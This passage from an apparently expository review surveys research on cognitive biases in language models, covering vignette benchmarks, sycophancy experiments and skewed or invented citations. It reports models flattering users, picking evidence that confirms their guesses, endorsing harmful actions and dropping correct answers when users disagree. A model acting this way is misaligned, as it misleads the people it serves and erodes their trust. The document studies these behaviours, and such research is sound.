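In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons, testing 45 models for eight biases. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios by hand and varied the details automatically to produce 5,500 versions. They posed each version at five levels of detail and collected more than 2.8 million answers. In a confirmation scenario, someone with a fever and a sore throat assumes it is flu, the doctor mentions signs of strep throat, and the model is asked which medicine to request. In an availability scenario, the user has just heard about a plane crash and wonders whether to fly.

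The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. The share also varied widely between biases, as the table shows for five of the eight. Representativeness here means judging by how well something fits a stereotype, such as guessing someone's job from their clothes.

| Share of biased answers | Confirmation | Availability | Anchoring | Framing | Representativeness |
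|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 4% | 21% | 19% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 11% | 21% | 26% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60% | 36% | 44% | 70% | 57% |
| Average of all models | 12% | 17% | 37% | 47% | 53% |

The models were best at avoiding confirmation and availability bias. Larger models were less biased, up to a point. In the Qwen2.5 family, the overall share of biased answers fell from 57% with 0.5 billion parameters to 41% with 3 billion and 31% with 32 billion, then stayed at 31% with 72 billion. Knipper and colleagues also report a 39.5% benefit from exceeding 32 billion parameters. However, in the abstract they describe this figure as the share of cases that improved, and in the main text they describe it as the largest improvement, so the Qwen2.5 results are a clearer guide to the effect of size.

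The scenarios have no control version, so these percentages are not bias scores. A model that guesses between two or three options will often pick the biased one, so the 57% for the smallest Qwen may reflect guessing more than bias. A model that leans too far the other way, for instance by distrusting every first diagnosis, counts as unbiased. The percentages also compare models only with each other, not with people.

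Selection bias was not among the eight, but Malberg and colleagues tested one form of it, survivorship bias, on 20 models in 2024. It was among the strongest of their 30 biases, with an average score of +0.41. GPT-4o scored 0.79 for survivorship bias, but only 0.13 for availability bias and 0.00 for confirmation bias. A researcher who asks a model what a set of published successes has in common gives it the same kind of one-sided sample as the survivorship vignettes do.

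Among Meta's Llama models, the score for this bias rose with size, from about 0.1 for the two smallest to 0.39 with 8 billion parameters, 0.73 with 70 billion and 0.82 with 405 billion. The smallest models may have scored low only because they answered erratically, but that would not explain the rise from 8 billion to 405 billion. All these models are now out of date. Neither Knipper's study nor the later one by Kraishan included survivorship bias.

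*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) proposes a general rule for which biases fade as models advance. On questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like and less rational answers. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six such questions, and the later Claude 3 Haiku to three. On questions about beliefs, such as how likely something is, more advanced models gave more rational answers. The low scores for availability fit this rule. Survivorship bias does not, because it affects beliefs about what the evidence shows but was stronger in the larger Llama models.

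### Availability and confirmation in people and models

Few of these studies gave people and models the same questions. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (Grander, Mosub and Kordova, 2026) did so for availability and confirmation bias. It compared 169 people with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in English, Hebrew and Russian in August 2025.

The confirmation question adapts another of Wason's experiments, the selection task. An airline agent must enforce the rule that passengers flying abroad show a passport. One passenger is flying to London and one to Boston. A third shows a passport and a fourth an identity card. The agent needs to check the London passenger's document and the identity card holder's destination, since only those two passengers could be breaking the rule. In English, 19% of people chose correctly, while each model did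 so in at least 84% of runs. In Russian, however, GPT-4o chose correctly in 45% of runs, slightly below the 49% of people who did.

Two questions tested for availability bias. The first was whether R is more common as the first or the third letter of English words. People tend to say the first, because words are easier to recall by their opening letter. Only 24% of people correctly chose the third, compared with 59% of GPT-4o's runs, 72% of Claude's and 95% of Gemini's. The second question was whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. In a large collection of news text, "no" is more common. When the question was in English, 16 of 58 people chose "no", but GPT-4o chose it in only 2 of 58 runs. In Hebrew, GPT-4o answered correctly 84% of the time.

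GPT-4o was thus less biased than people on one availability question and apparently more biased on the other. The wrong answer about "yes" and "no" may not come from availability, though, and three questions are too few to characterise a model. The instructions also differed slightly, because the researchers told only the models to ignore anything they knew about well-known puzzles.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, tested many more biases but took their human figures from earlier publications. GPT-4o, DeepSeek v2.5 and two large Qwen models were less susceptible than people to most of the decision biases tested, which included availability bias and confirmation bias. These results agree with Grander's on most questions, though the human figures come from different samples and settings.

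### Kraishan's reversed biases

The claim that some biases are reversed in newer models rests mainly on an experiment by Kraishan, which used five vignettes for each of six biases from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues. It tested seven models, all released in 2025 or later: two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen3. The experiment collected ten answers to each version of a vignette and used several settings for the length of reasoning, for a total of 12,350 calls.

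Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, averaging between 0.11 and 0.20 in every model. Availability averaged −0.04, close enough to zero for Kraishan to class it as absent. Confirmation averaged −0.14 and was negative in all seven models. Taken at face value, this means models counted more objections as relevant after deciding on a proposal, whereas people tend to count fewer.

The small number of vignettes limits how far these results extend. Asking seven models the same question ten times shows reliably how they answer that question, but not how they would answer other questions about the same bias. Kraishan therefore treated each vignette as a single observation, giving five per bias. With five observations, an average must be at least 2.78 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and further still when a study tests six biases at once. With hundreds, about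 2 would be enough. The average for confirmation bias was 2.38 standard errors below zero, and only anchoring and framing met the threshold. If 20 vignettes had shown the same average and spread, the standard error would have been half as large and confirmation bias would have met it easily.

The direction of the reversals is also uncertain. On the same benchmark, the 20 older models averaged +0.41 for framing and +0.33 for loss aversion, while the newer models averaged −0.34 and −0.59. Kraishan suggests that training on human preferences may have pushed newer models past neutrality. A model that simply chose the option worth most on average would also get a negative score for loss aversion.

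A difference between the two formulas could also explain this. Malberg and colleagues subtract the answer in the changed version from the answer in the control version, while Kraishan does the opposite. Both then multiply by k, the number that marks the human direction. Kraishan applied the benchmark's k "as specified", so unless its sign was adjusted for the new formula, a human-like shift would appear as a negative score. Kraishan states, however, that positive scores mean the human direction. A simple sign error would also not explain why anchoring came out positive, but the benchmark's full formula can measure distance from a reference value such as an anchor, so anchoring may be a special case. Until other researchers check this with the code and data Kraishan released, the size of these shifts is better established than their direction.

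### Whether longer reasoning helps

A possible sign error would not affect Kraishan's main question, which was whether longer reasoning makes a bias smaller in either direction. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers measure the length of those steps in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, then recorded how many each model actually used on average:

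| Limit requested | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

All requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to different companies' models, and the limit on reasoning worked differently for each model. Claude stayed within the limit but used far less than the higher limits allowed. For GPT-5.1, OpenRouter converted the limit into a general effort level, so three different limits produced the same amount of reasoning. The limit had no effect on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which kept reasoning even when it was set to zero.

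Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the size of the bias in any model. Reasoning models were also no less biased than comparable models that answered directly. Their bias was 0.03 higher on average, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.07. But only Claude's reasoning varied much in length, and it ranged only from nothing to a few hundred words. The experiment is therefore evidence against a benefit from short deliberation on these vignettes, but it did not test much longer reasoning.

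Other results suggest that reasoning helps with some questions. In Knipper and colleagues' data, the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave biased answers to 18% of framing questions, compared with 40% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. One of their framing examples is a choice between a surgeon with an 11% death rate and one with an 83% success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon is better. No such calculation gives the answer to the management decisions in Kraishan's vignettes. Working step by step may remove a bias when the answer can be calculated, but do little when the question calls for judgement.

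### How far the vignettes can be trusted

Low scores on bias tests are less reassuring if the tests were in the models' training data. The classic experiments on human bias appear in many textbooks, usually with the right answer beside the common mistake. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new puzzles to avoid this problem, but many of them followed a fixed pattern. On one type, davinci-003's accuracy rose from 2% to 92% when it was given two solved examples. ChatGPT may have done well because its training included many similar puzzles.

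*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested this on newer models, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models were almost perfect on most famous probability paradoxes, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers hid the same mathematics in a different story. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original problems, so the drop may understate how much the models rely on familiarity.

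One of their problems is a variant of the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door without a car, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door. In the variant, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens at random one of the unchosen doors with a sheep behind it and reveals the ordinary sheep.

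The host has revealed the ordinary sheep, so the contestant must have picked either the valuable sheep or the car. The host was certain to reveal the ordinary sheep if the contestant had picked the valuable one, but would have revealed it only half the time if the contestant had picked the car. The chance that the chosen door hides the valuable sheep is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3, and the contestant should stay. Several models gave the answer "switch", which is correct for the famous version of the puzzle. This resembles availability bias in models, since they gave the best-known answer instead of the correct one.

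Reading about a bias can make a model repeat it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B the abstracts of three reviews of research on loss aversion, then offered them bets with possible gains and losses. The reviews estimated that people weigh a loss 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as an equal gain. The more loss aversion the research reported, the more the models showed in their own choices, even though the text described it as a bias. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so they may have interpreted the task as answering the way the people in the studies would. Even so, recognising a bias could raise a model's vignette scores as well as lower them.

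How well models do also depends on the question format. Avena and colleagues asked almost all their questions in both multiple-choice and open form, and the models did worse on the open ones. They suggest that seeing the correct option can hint at how to reach it. A conversation offers even less help, because the user may not realise there is a decision to make. A model that correctly marks an objection as relevant when it appears in a list may still fail to raise it when a scientist asks for comments on a draft.

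For two of the three biases, the vignettes also cover only part of the definition. Confirmation vignettes mostly supply the evidence, so they do not test how a model gathers its own. Availability vignettes supply a vivid story and check whether it sways the model. When Knipper and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B about flying after a recent crash, it replied that flying is among the safest ways to travel. That answer is correct, but people also commonly write it in reply to this worry, so a model that favoured the most common statement in its training text would pass. A better test of that tendency would use a task where the familiar answer is not the best one, such as recalling papers on a subject without a list to choose from.

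Even if the reversals are real, they do not show good judgement, because the wording of the framing vignettes still moved the answers by about a third of the scale. Kraishan points out that an auditor who checks only for human-like bias would miss this effect. Remedies designed for people could also make a reversed bias worse. Researchers often counter confirmation bias by asking a colleague to look harder for objections. If a model already gives objections too much weight after reaching a decision, the same request could lead it to abandon a sound hypothesis.

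## The view that the bias arises between user and model

Vignette tests examine a model without a user who already has an opinion, and some researchers think this leaves out the main source of error. People who consult a chatbot usually reveal what they already think, and the reply may then consist mostly of evidence that fits their view. Even a model that passed every vignette test, or one that never stated a falsehood, could mislead its users this way.

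Batista and Griffiths (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They argue that even a user with no confirmation bias, who weighs each piece of evidence exactly as probability theory prescribes, will grow confident in a false hypothesis if she mistakes the chatbot's examples for a fair sample of the world.

### Updating on evidence that fits one's own guess

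The argument depends on Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a belief given new data. The revised probability of a hypothesis h is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of the data if h is true. Suppose a user has seen initial data, d0, and gives each hypothesis a probability p(h | d0). She picks one hypothesis, h*, tells the chatbot about it and asks for more evidence. The more probable she finds a hypothesis, the more likely she is to pick it.

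Consider first a chatbot that ignores h* and draws its examples from the true process. After n examples, the logarithm of her probability for h is, apart from a constant that is the same for every hypothesis,

log p(h | d0) + log p(d1 | h) + … + log p(dn | h)

The first term, the user's initial opinion, stays fixed while the others accumulate, so it matters less as examples are added. With many examples, the sum of the other terms is close to n times the average log-probability that h gives to data from the true process. This average is highest when h matches the true process exactly. If the user's hypotheses include one that does, her belief in it approaches certainty.

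Now suppose the chatbot draws its examples from p(d | h*), the data that would occur if her guess were right. She doesn't know this and updates as before. Batista and Griffiths calculate her average belief after one example, taken over all the hypotheses she might have stated and all the examples the chatbot might have returned:

1. An example d1 appears with total probability Σ p(d1 | h*) p(h* | d0), where the sum runs over every hypothesis she might have stated.
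2. After seeing d1, her belief in h is p(d1 | h) p(h | d0) divided by Σ p(d1 | h′) p(h′ | d0), where the sum again runs over every hypothesis.
3. The average is the belief in step 2 multiplied by the probability in step 1, added up over all possible examples. The two sums are the same, so they cancel.
4. This leaves p(d1 | h) p(h | d0), added up over all examples. The probabilities that h gives to all possible examples add up to 1, so the result is p(h | d0).

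The average belief after the example is therefore the same as before, and this is true of every later round. A large group of users could keep consulting the chatbot and their average belief would get no closer to the truth.

Individual users do change their minds. A user's beliefs converge on whatever hypothesis generates the examples she sees. The first chatbot generated them from the truth, but this one keeps generating them from her own guess, h*. Users who guessed differently therefore drift apart as each becomes more certain, and only those who started with the right guess end up right.

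### A worked example

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of Wason's number task in which the true rule is that all three numbers are even. If, to keep the arithmetic simple, we count only rising triples of even numbers up to 20, there are 120, and 8 of them go up by twos, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. Each of those 8 has a probability of 1/8 under the narrow rule "even numbers going up by two" and 1/120 under the broad rule "even numbers". A triple such as 8-10-12 is therefore 15 times as likely under the narrow rule, so seeing it multiplies the odds in that rule's favour by 15. Three such triples, counting the opening 2-4-6, multiply the odds by 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375. A user who began with no preference between the two rules would then be 99.97% sure of the narrow rule, which is wrong.

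A single triple such as 2-8-14 would have ruled out the narrow rule. A chatbot that picked at random from the 120 triples would produce one that ruled it out 112 times in 120. Only one user in 225 would see 2-4-6 followed by two more triples that both went up by twos.

Applying the same numbers to 1,600 users with no initial preference shows why the average doesn't move. After 2-4-6 they all favour the narrow rule by 15 to 1, so about 1,500 state that rule and 100 state the broad one, which is true. The chatbot gives the 1,500 another triple that goes up by twos. Of the other 100, about 93 receive a triple that breaks the narrow rule, and 7 happen to receive one that goes up by twos. About 1,507 users now give the true rule a chance of 1 in 226, and the other 93 are certain of it. The average across all 1,600 users is one sixteenth, as it was before the chatbot replied.

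This depends on what the user assumes about the source of the triples. If she knew that the chatbot was choosing them to fit her guess, she would expect something like 8-10-12 whichever rule was true, and would learn nothing from it. The students in Wason's original task were in that position because they chose the triples themselves. 8-10-12 fits both rules, so a perfect reasoner would have gained no confidence from hearing "yes". When a chatbot supplies the same triple, it looks like independent evidence to a user who doesn't know how it was chosen.

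### The experiment with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online to play the game with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, the participant saw a triple, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The first triple was always 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the other two. Each participant used one of five versions of the chatbot. The table shows, for the 504 people who stated a final rule, the share who found the correct one.

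| Version | Instructions to the chatbot | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Show triples from a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Show triples that fit the true rule but break the participant's | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praise the participant's thinking (nothing about which triples to show) | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Show triples that fit both rules | 8.4% |
| Default | Run the game, with no instructions about which triples to show | 5.9% |

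Confidence changed as the theory predicts. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with random triples.

The results for discovery were more mixed. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming triples than with disconfirming ones. The difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.143), and the 95% interval ran from 14.5 points lower to 2.9 points higher. Fewer people also found the rule with the default chatbot than with the disconfirming one, but this difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The clearest difference was almost 24 points, between random triples and the default chatbot, but that comparison was not among the main predictions.

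The scoring may explain why random triples worked better than disconfirming ones. Only "even numbers" counted as correct, not "increasing even numbers". The triple 2-8-14 refutes "going up by two", but it still rises in equal steps, so a participant could move to another rule that was too narrow. A random triple such as 14-2-8 refutes many narrow rules at once. If this is right, people benefited more from a representative sample than from contradiction itself. The confirming chatbot would then have done harm through selection bias in its choice of examples.

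Seven in ten people failed even with random triples. A perfect reasoner choosing between just two rules would almost always have succeeded, but participants had many more rules to consider. Their confidence fell steeply, which suggests that many realised their rule was wrong without finding the right one.

More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If most of those who left would have failed, the random group's 29.5% success rate is too high. But dropout is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Even if one in five of the random group had left without stating a rule, and all of them would have failed, the rate would still be about 24%.

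Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary chatbot behaves like one told to confirm the user's hypothesis. Their statistical test of that similarity was loose, because it allowed the two discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default group's rate. They suggest several reasons why a model might choose confirming examples unprompted, including that it may treat a stated hypothesis as a request for support and that training on human ratings may have favoured agreement. The experiment tested only GPT-5.1, and OpenAI has since released several newer models.

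### Misleading people with true statements

None of the triples in the confirming version was false. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used simulations to study how much damage true but selected evidence can do. Their simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot sees two pieces of evidence and reports one. If vaccines are safe, each piece has a 60% chance of suggesting that they are and a 40% chance of suggesting that they are not.

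An impartial chatbot reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random, so 40% of what the user sees is misleading. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot reports whichever piece supports the opinion she has just stated. If she has said that vaccines are dangerous when they are safe, at least one of the two pieces will support her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An impartial chatbot would support her about 60% of the time if vaccines really were dangerous, so a long series of accurate reports from the sycophantic one looks to her like evidence of danger.

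Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the falsehood. When the chatbot could also invent evidence, this almost never happened with an impartial chatbot but happened half the time with one that was sycophantic in every round. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate without eliminating it, as did telling the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. These users reason perfectly and have no other source of information, so the simulations show only that the harm is possible. How common it is depends on how sycophantic real models are and how real people respond to them.

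### How often models side with the user

Sycophancy is easiest to measure on questions with a right answer. Batista and Griffiths cite two such tests from 2025. Fanous and colleagues found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases on medical and mathematical questions. In 14.7% of cases, the model abandoned a correct answer after the user disagreed. Wang and colleagues added statements such as "I believe the answer is X", where X was wrong, and models from seven families agreed with the wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average.

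Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use a broader definition that includes approval of the user's actions and self-image. A model that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user's words but still takes her side. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, on three collections of text:

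- On 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers approved of the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher.
- On 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" in which the community had blamed the poster, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.
- On 6,560 descriptions of harmful actions, some of them deceitful or illegal, the models approved 47% of the time.

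The paper reports that models affirm users 49% more often than people do. According to Stanford University (2026), that figure covers the first two collections. The 49% is a difference in percentage points. The Decoder reports that individual models scored between 38 and 55 points above the human rate. On general advice, the models therefore approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people.

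The comparison with people has drawn criticism. The human approval rate on the Reddit posts is 0% by design, because Cheng and colleagues selected only posts in which the community had blamed the poster. Every approval by a model therefore counts as excessive, even where many readers would have sided with the poster. The human answers to the general questions came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, according to the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to these baselines in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In passages that Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026) quotes, Meng points out that highly rated comments may not resemble real conversations, in which people also flatter one another. Reddit's verdicts also have biases. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions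 of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) links judgements on the forum to intergroup bias, using 126,716 comments from 2018 to 2022.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is perfect. They chose people with no stake in the dispute because users often see a chatbot as a neutral outsider, and they found similar results with paid online workers as the baseline. They leave open whether friends or relatives would differ less from the models. That uncertainty matters less for scientific questions, because a researcher asking whether the data support a hypothesis needs a referee's standard rather than a friend's.

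Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test whether approval affects users. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a 7-point scale than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The experiment had no neutral version, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read "neutral" answers as approval.

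### Leading questions and narrow questions

A user's wording can shape the answer even if the model has no general tendency to flatter. Du (2025), in *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots*, gives the example of asking why a theory is definitely true. The most likely continuation of that question accepts its premise. Later answers build on the earlier ones, which reinforces the premise. Du proposes this mechanism but does not test it.

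Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, measured how a single added sentence affected models' accuracy on questions with two possible answers. On questions about whether statements about sport were plausible, GPT-3.5 answered 79.7% correctly. When the user added "I think the answer is (B)" and asked for the model's view, its accuracy fell to 72.3%. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, from 82.0% to 81.3%. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, fell much further on questions about company accounts, from 74.6% to 51.9%. Suggesting (A) instead lowered it only to 72.2%, so the effect depended heavily on which option the user named.

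Sun and Kok also tried to introduce availability bias by having the user mention a recent news article that supported a statement. This lowered accuracy by 1.3 points for GPT-4 and by 10.1 for Vicuna-7B, another small open model. But in the same sentence, the user also concluded that the statement was likely to be true. The models may have deferred to the user, as they did when the user suggested an answer, rather than given extra weight to recent news. All four models are long out of date.

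A question can also be too narrow without containing a false premise. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examined this in 21 studies, with a total of 9,906 participants according to *Search Engine Results and Confirmation Bias* (Price, 2025). Someone who suspects caffeine is harmful may search for "caffeine health risks", while someone who thinks it is healthy searches for "caffeine health benefits". Both get relevant results, but neither sees much that would change their mind. The effect appeared with both Google and ChatGPT. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?*, Urminsky says that people let their preconceptions into their questions without necessarily meaning to.

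Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots on the same version of ChatGPT to test whether narrow answers, and not just stubborn users, were responsible. One answered only the question asked, while the other gave a broader answer that included pros and cons. The broader answers changed people's beliefs more. According to PsyPost's *Scientists show how you're unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble*, users rated them just as useful and relevant as the narrow ones. Leung and Urminsky had less success prompting users to correct for their own narrow searches.

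Unlike the process that Batista and Griffiths describe, narrow search mainly stops beliefs from changing when they should. Its effect also depends on what sources are available. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* reports that web searches reduced belief in misinformation about Korean residents of Japan, most of all among people who were inclined to believe it and were told to look for support. If most pages about a false claim debunk it, even a one-sided search will turn up the correction. Researchers have less protection when a scientific question is unsettled, because they can find respectable papers on whichever side they ask about.

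### Whether conversations push people further

If the exchange itself creates bias, people should hold more extreme views, or be more certain of them, after talking with a chatbot. Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) with 3,285 people, four models and four political topics, including gun control. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People also judged the sycophantic chatbots to be unbiased. The chatbots' one-sided choice of facts caused the change in attitudes, while their praise and validation only made the conversation more enjoyable. This supports Batista and Griffiths's emphasis on which evidence the user sees.

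But the chatbots that changed attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' work were instructed to be sycophantic or disagreeable. Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the most serious challenge to this view. In March 2026, they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger or estimating a probability after receiving new information. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked for up to four minutes with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some used an ordinary version, and others used one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

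Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who decided alone. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on the questions with a correct answer. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% expected the two groups to end up further apart, which is what should happen if sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour.

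The ordinary chatbot was nevertheless sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. With the more sycophantic version, the share was 77%, and the two groups ended up about as far apart as they would have been without any conversation. Sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, but only enough to cancel out the effect of the useful information in the chatbot's answers.

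The two experiments differ in how much contrary evidence reached the user. Batista and Griffiths's derivation assumes that every example comes from the user's own hypothesis. In Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary conversations, 38% of the considerations went against the participant. A few good objections can be enough to change a decision, just as one triple can refute a rule. Conlon and Schwardmann add that people who know chatbots flatter may discount what they hear. In line with this, choices converged more among participants who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users.

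Conlon and Schwardmann's results also complicate the claim that users want sycophancy. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and Rathje preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that disapproved of them or disagreed with them. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one, people found the sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Users may like roughly the amount of agreement that current models already provide.

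None of these decisions involved a belief the participant had held for years, the way a scientist may have believed a hypothesis. New information is more likely to help when the task is unfamiliar and the person's initial leaning is weak. Also, when people's choices converge on a matter of taste, they have not necessarily chosen better.

To see whether their chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance had not grown since 2024. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The comparison covered only each model's first reply, and no participants talked to these models.

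## Which papers models recall and choose

Models showed little availability bias in vignettes, but vignettes mostly test whether a vivid story sways an answer. Finding papers is a more demanding test, because a model's training text mentions some papers thousands of times and others hardly at all. A biologist who asks a chatbot for the key papers on a protein may get whatever the model can produce from memory. If the chatbot searches a database first, it must still pick a few papers from a long list. Availability bias could affect what the model recalls, and if it picked an unrepresentative set from the list, the biologist's reading would have selection bias. Researchers have tested recall and choice separately.

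### Why famous papers are easier to recall

Models learn references the same way they learn findings, through repetition. Every paper that cites a famous article repeats its title and authors, as do many lecture notes and blog posts. A paper's citation count is therefore a rough measure of how often the reference appeared in the model's training data.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, used this measure to study GPT-4.1. The model had to name five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics without access to a search engine. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct in every detail, 68 pointed to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count:

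similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

Similarity measures how closely the wording of the model's reference matches that of the true one, with 1 meaning a match. A tenfold increase in citations adds about 0.2 (0.088 × 2.3) to similarity, whether the count goes from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. For papers with about 1,200 citations or more, GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost word for word. It needed fewer repetitions to get titles and first authors right than it did for journal names and page numbers.

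A model that only partly remembers a paper can still produce a correctly formatted reference. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 about a marketing technique, the model gave a reference that combined author names from one real publication, the start of a title from another and the journal of a third. Niimi's sample is small and covers one field and one model. It also leaves out papers that GPT-4.1 never named, and most neglected work would be among them.

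Uneven recall can leave a reading list unrepresentative even after someone has removed the made-up references. Suppose a model tries to name 50 famous papers and 50 obscure ones, and gets 90% of the famous ones right but only 30% of the obscure ones. Removing the false references leaves 45 famous papers and 15 obscure ones, which raises the share of famous papers from half to three quarters.

### Reference lists written from memory

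Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, measured the skew on a much larger scale. They took 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021 in leading journals across many fields. For each one, they gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many references as the paper had. About 43% of GPT-4o's roughly 275,000 references matched a real publication in their database. Of these, about 90% were among the most cited 10% of papers in their field and year. Over 60% were among the most cited 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

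The loss of obscure papers, as in the example above, cannot explain the whole gap. Algaba and colleagues also compared each of GPT-4o's lists with an equally long list of the most cited references in the real paper, and GPT-4o's references were still more highly cited. If GPT-4o had aimed for the same references as the real paper and failed only on the less famous ones, the two lists should have been about equally cited.

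This is a fairly clear case of amplification, because the same papers provide a human baseline. Human authors also favour well-known work, a tendency the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect in 1968, but GPT-4o did so more strongly. However, the authors could search databases and had months to read, while GPT-4o worked from memory, so the comparison shows the effect of replacing a literature search with a model's recall. It doesn't show that a model with the same resources would choose worse. GPT-4o's real references also fitted the subject of each paper about as well as the authors' own, so a reader checking them for relevance would have noticed nothing wrong.

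A smaller experiment helps explain the skew. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues removed the citation details from the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to supply the missing references. About 64% of GPT-4's references existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. Where GPT-4 invented a reference, the original tended to be a little-known paper.

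The researchers then told GPT-4 which references did not exist and asked it to replace them. The share of real references rose to about 87%, but the replacements had nearly the same characteristics as the earlier references, so the list was no more representative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also favoured highly cited work. Their developers have since replaced all three models.

### Filling gaps in published papers

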